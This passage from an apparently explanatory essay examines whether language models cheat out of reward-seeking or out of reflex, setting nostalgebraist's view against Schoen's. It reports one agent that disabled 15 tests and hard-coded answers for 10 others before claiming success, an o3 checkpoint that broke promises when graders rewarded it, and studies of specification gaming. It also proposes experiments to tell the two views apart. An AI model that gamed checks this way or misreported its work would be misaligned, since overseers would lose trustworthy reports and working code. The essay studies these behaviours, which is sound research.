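Nostalgebraist replied that he already accepted that models adapt to their beliefs about graders. He also found it plausible that other people often see reward hacking, since he was arguing that behaviour depends on context. Schoen considered this a weaker and more reasonable claim than the original post had suggested. The extent to which everyday work leads models to pursue reward is still disputed, as is whether the annoying habits seen in that work are related to pursuing reward.

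### Other explanations for the difference

Commenters on nostalgebraist's post suggested that supervision explains the difference better than whether a task looks graded. Greenblatt often leaves agents alone for long periods on very hard tasks, and he finds that cheating becomes more likely as agents put more work into a task. Nostalgebraist, by contrast, describes working with Sol mostly in conversation. One commenter described telling an agent to keep working until several hundred tests passed. He came back hours later to a report of success, but the agent had disabled 15 tests it considered impossible and hard-coded answers for 10 others.

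This happened in real use, so cheating is not confined to evaluations. But the task had a score, no supervision and some very hard parts, any of which could have caused the cheating. To separate these causes, a researcher could give an agent the same long, difficult job with and without a visible score, and with and without a person who replies at regular intervals. One case among Schoen's examples is hard for nostalgebraist to explain. The o3 checkpoint hardly mentioned graders on very simple Python exercises, although few tasks look more like graded work.

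*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the task's stated goal across eight settings, some of which did not involve programming. Cheating in tests is therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's models or to code, but this result doesn't show how often models cheat in everyday use.

*Why do models task game* found that, across many models, those that cheated more often on agent tasks also tended to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. This fits the reflex view better, because a general tendency to produce something that looks like an answer could explain both behaviors without any reasoning about a grader. The correlation could also come from the developers' priorities, and the study doesn't settle how much of the cheating was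 intended to deceive.

### What each view predicts when the reward changes

A reflex should persist after the reason for it has gone. Nostalgebraist's evidence is that Fable keeps using its phrases after a user objects, but the objection only gives the model information about the user. If the model uses the phrases to satisfy a judge that simply checks for them, the objection gives it no reason to stop. Nostalgebraist infers that the judge must work in roughly this way, because a judge that measured user satisfaction would detect the user's annoyance in the transcript. So we can't tell from their persistence whether the phrases are reflexes. A better test would change what the model believes about the judge.

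Let b be a behaviour and c the context in which the model is working. The effect of the belief is

D(c) = P(b | the grader rewards b, c) − P(b | the grader penalises b, c).

D is close to zero in every context for a pure reflex, and large in every context for a model that always pursues reward. Nostalgebraist's view implies that D is large when a task looks graded and close to zero in ordinary work. Schoen's view implies that D should also be clearly above zero in a fair amount of ordinary coding, even if smaller there.

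Late in the o3 run, the gap for breaking a promise was 78 percentage points, which rules out a pure reflex in that setting. The scoring-hint task in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* is harder to interpret, because the late checkpoint could have persisted under threat of an audit either by reflex or because it didn't believe the threat. Neither experiment covers everyday use. To measure D there, researchers could take the pairs of models they have already trained on opposite documents and give both long, unscored conversations like nostalgebraist's with Sol.

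The two views also predict different results when a developer changes the actual grader and continues training. A reflex should fade gradually, as attempts that contain it stop earning higher scores. A model that pursues reward could change its behaviour almost at once after working out what the new grader rewards. A sudden improvement would therefore be more worrying, because the model may have changed only its view of what earns reward.
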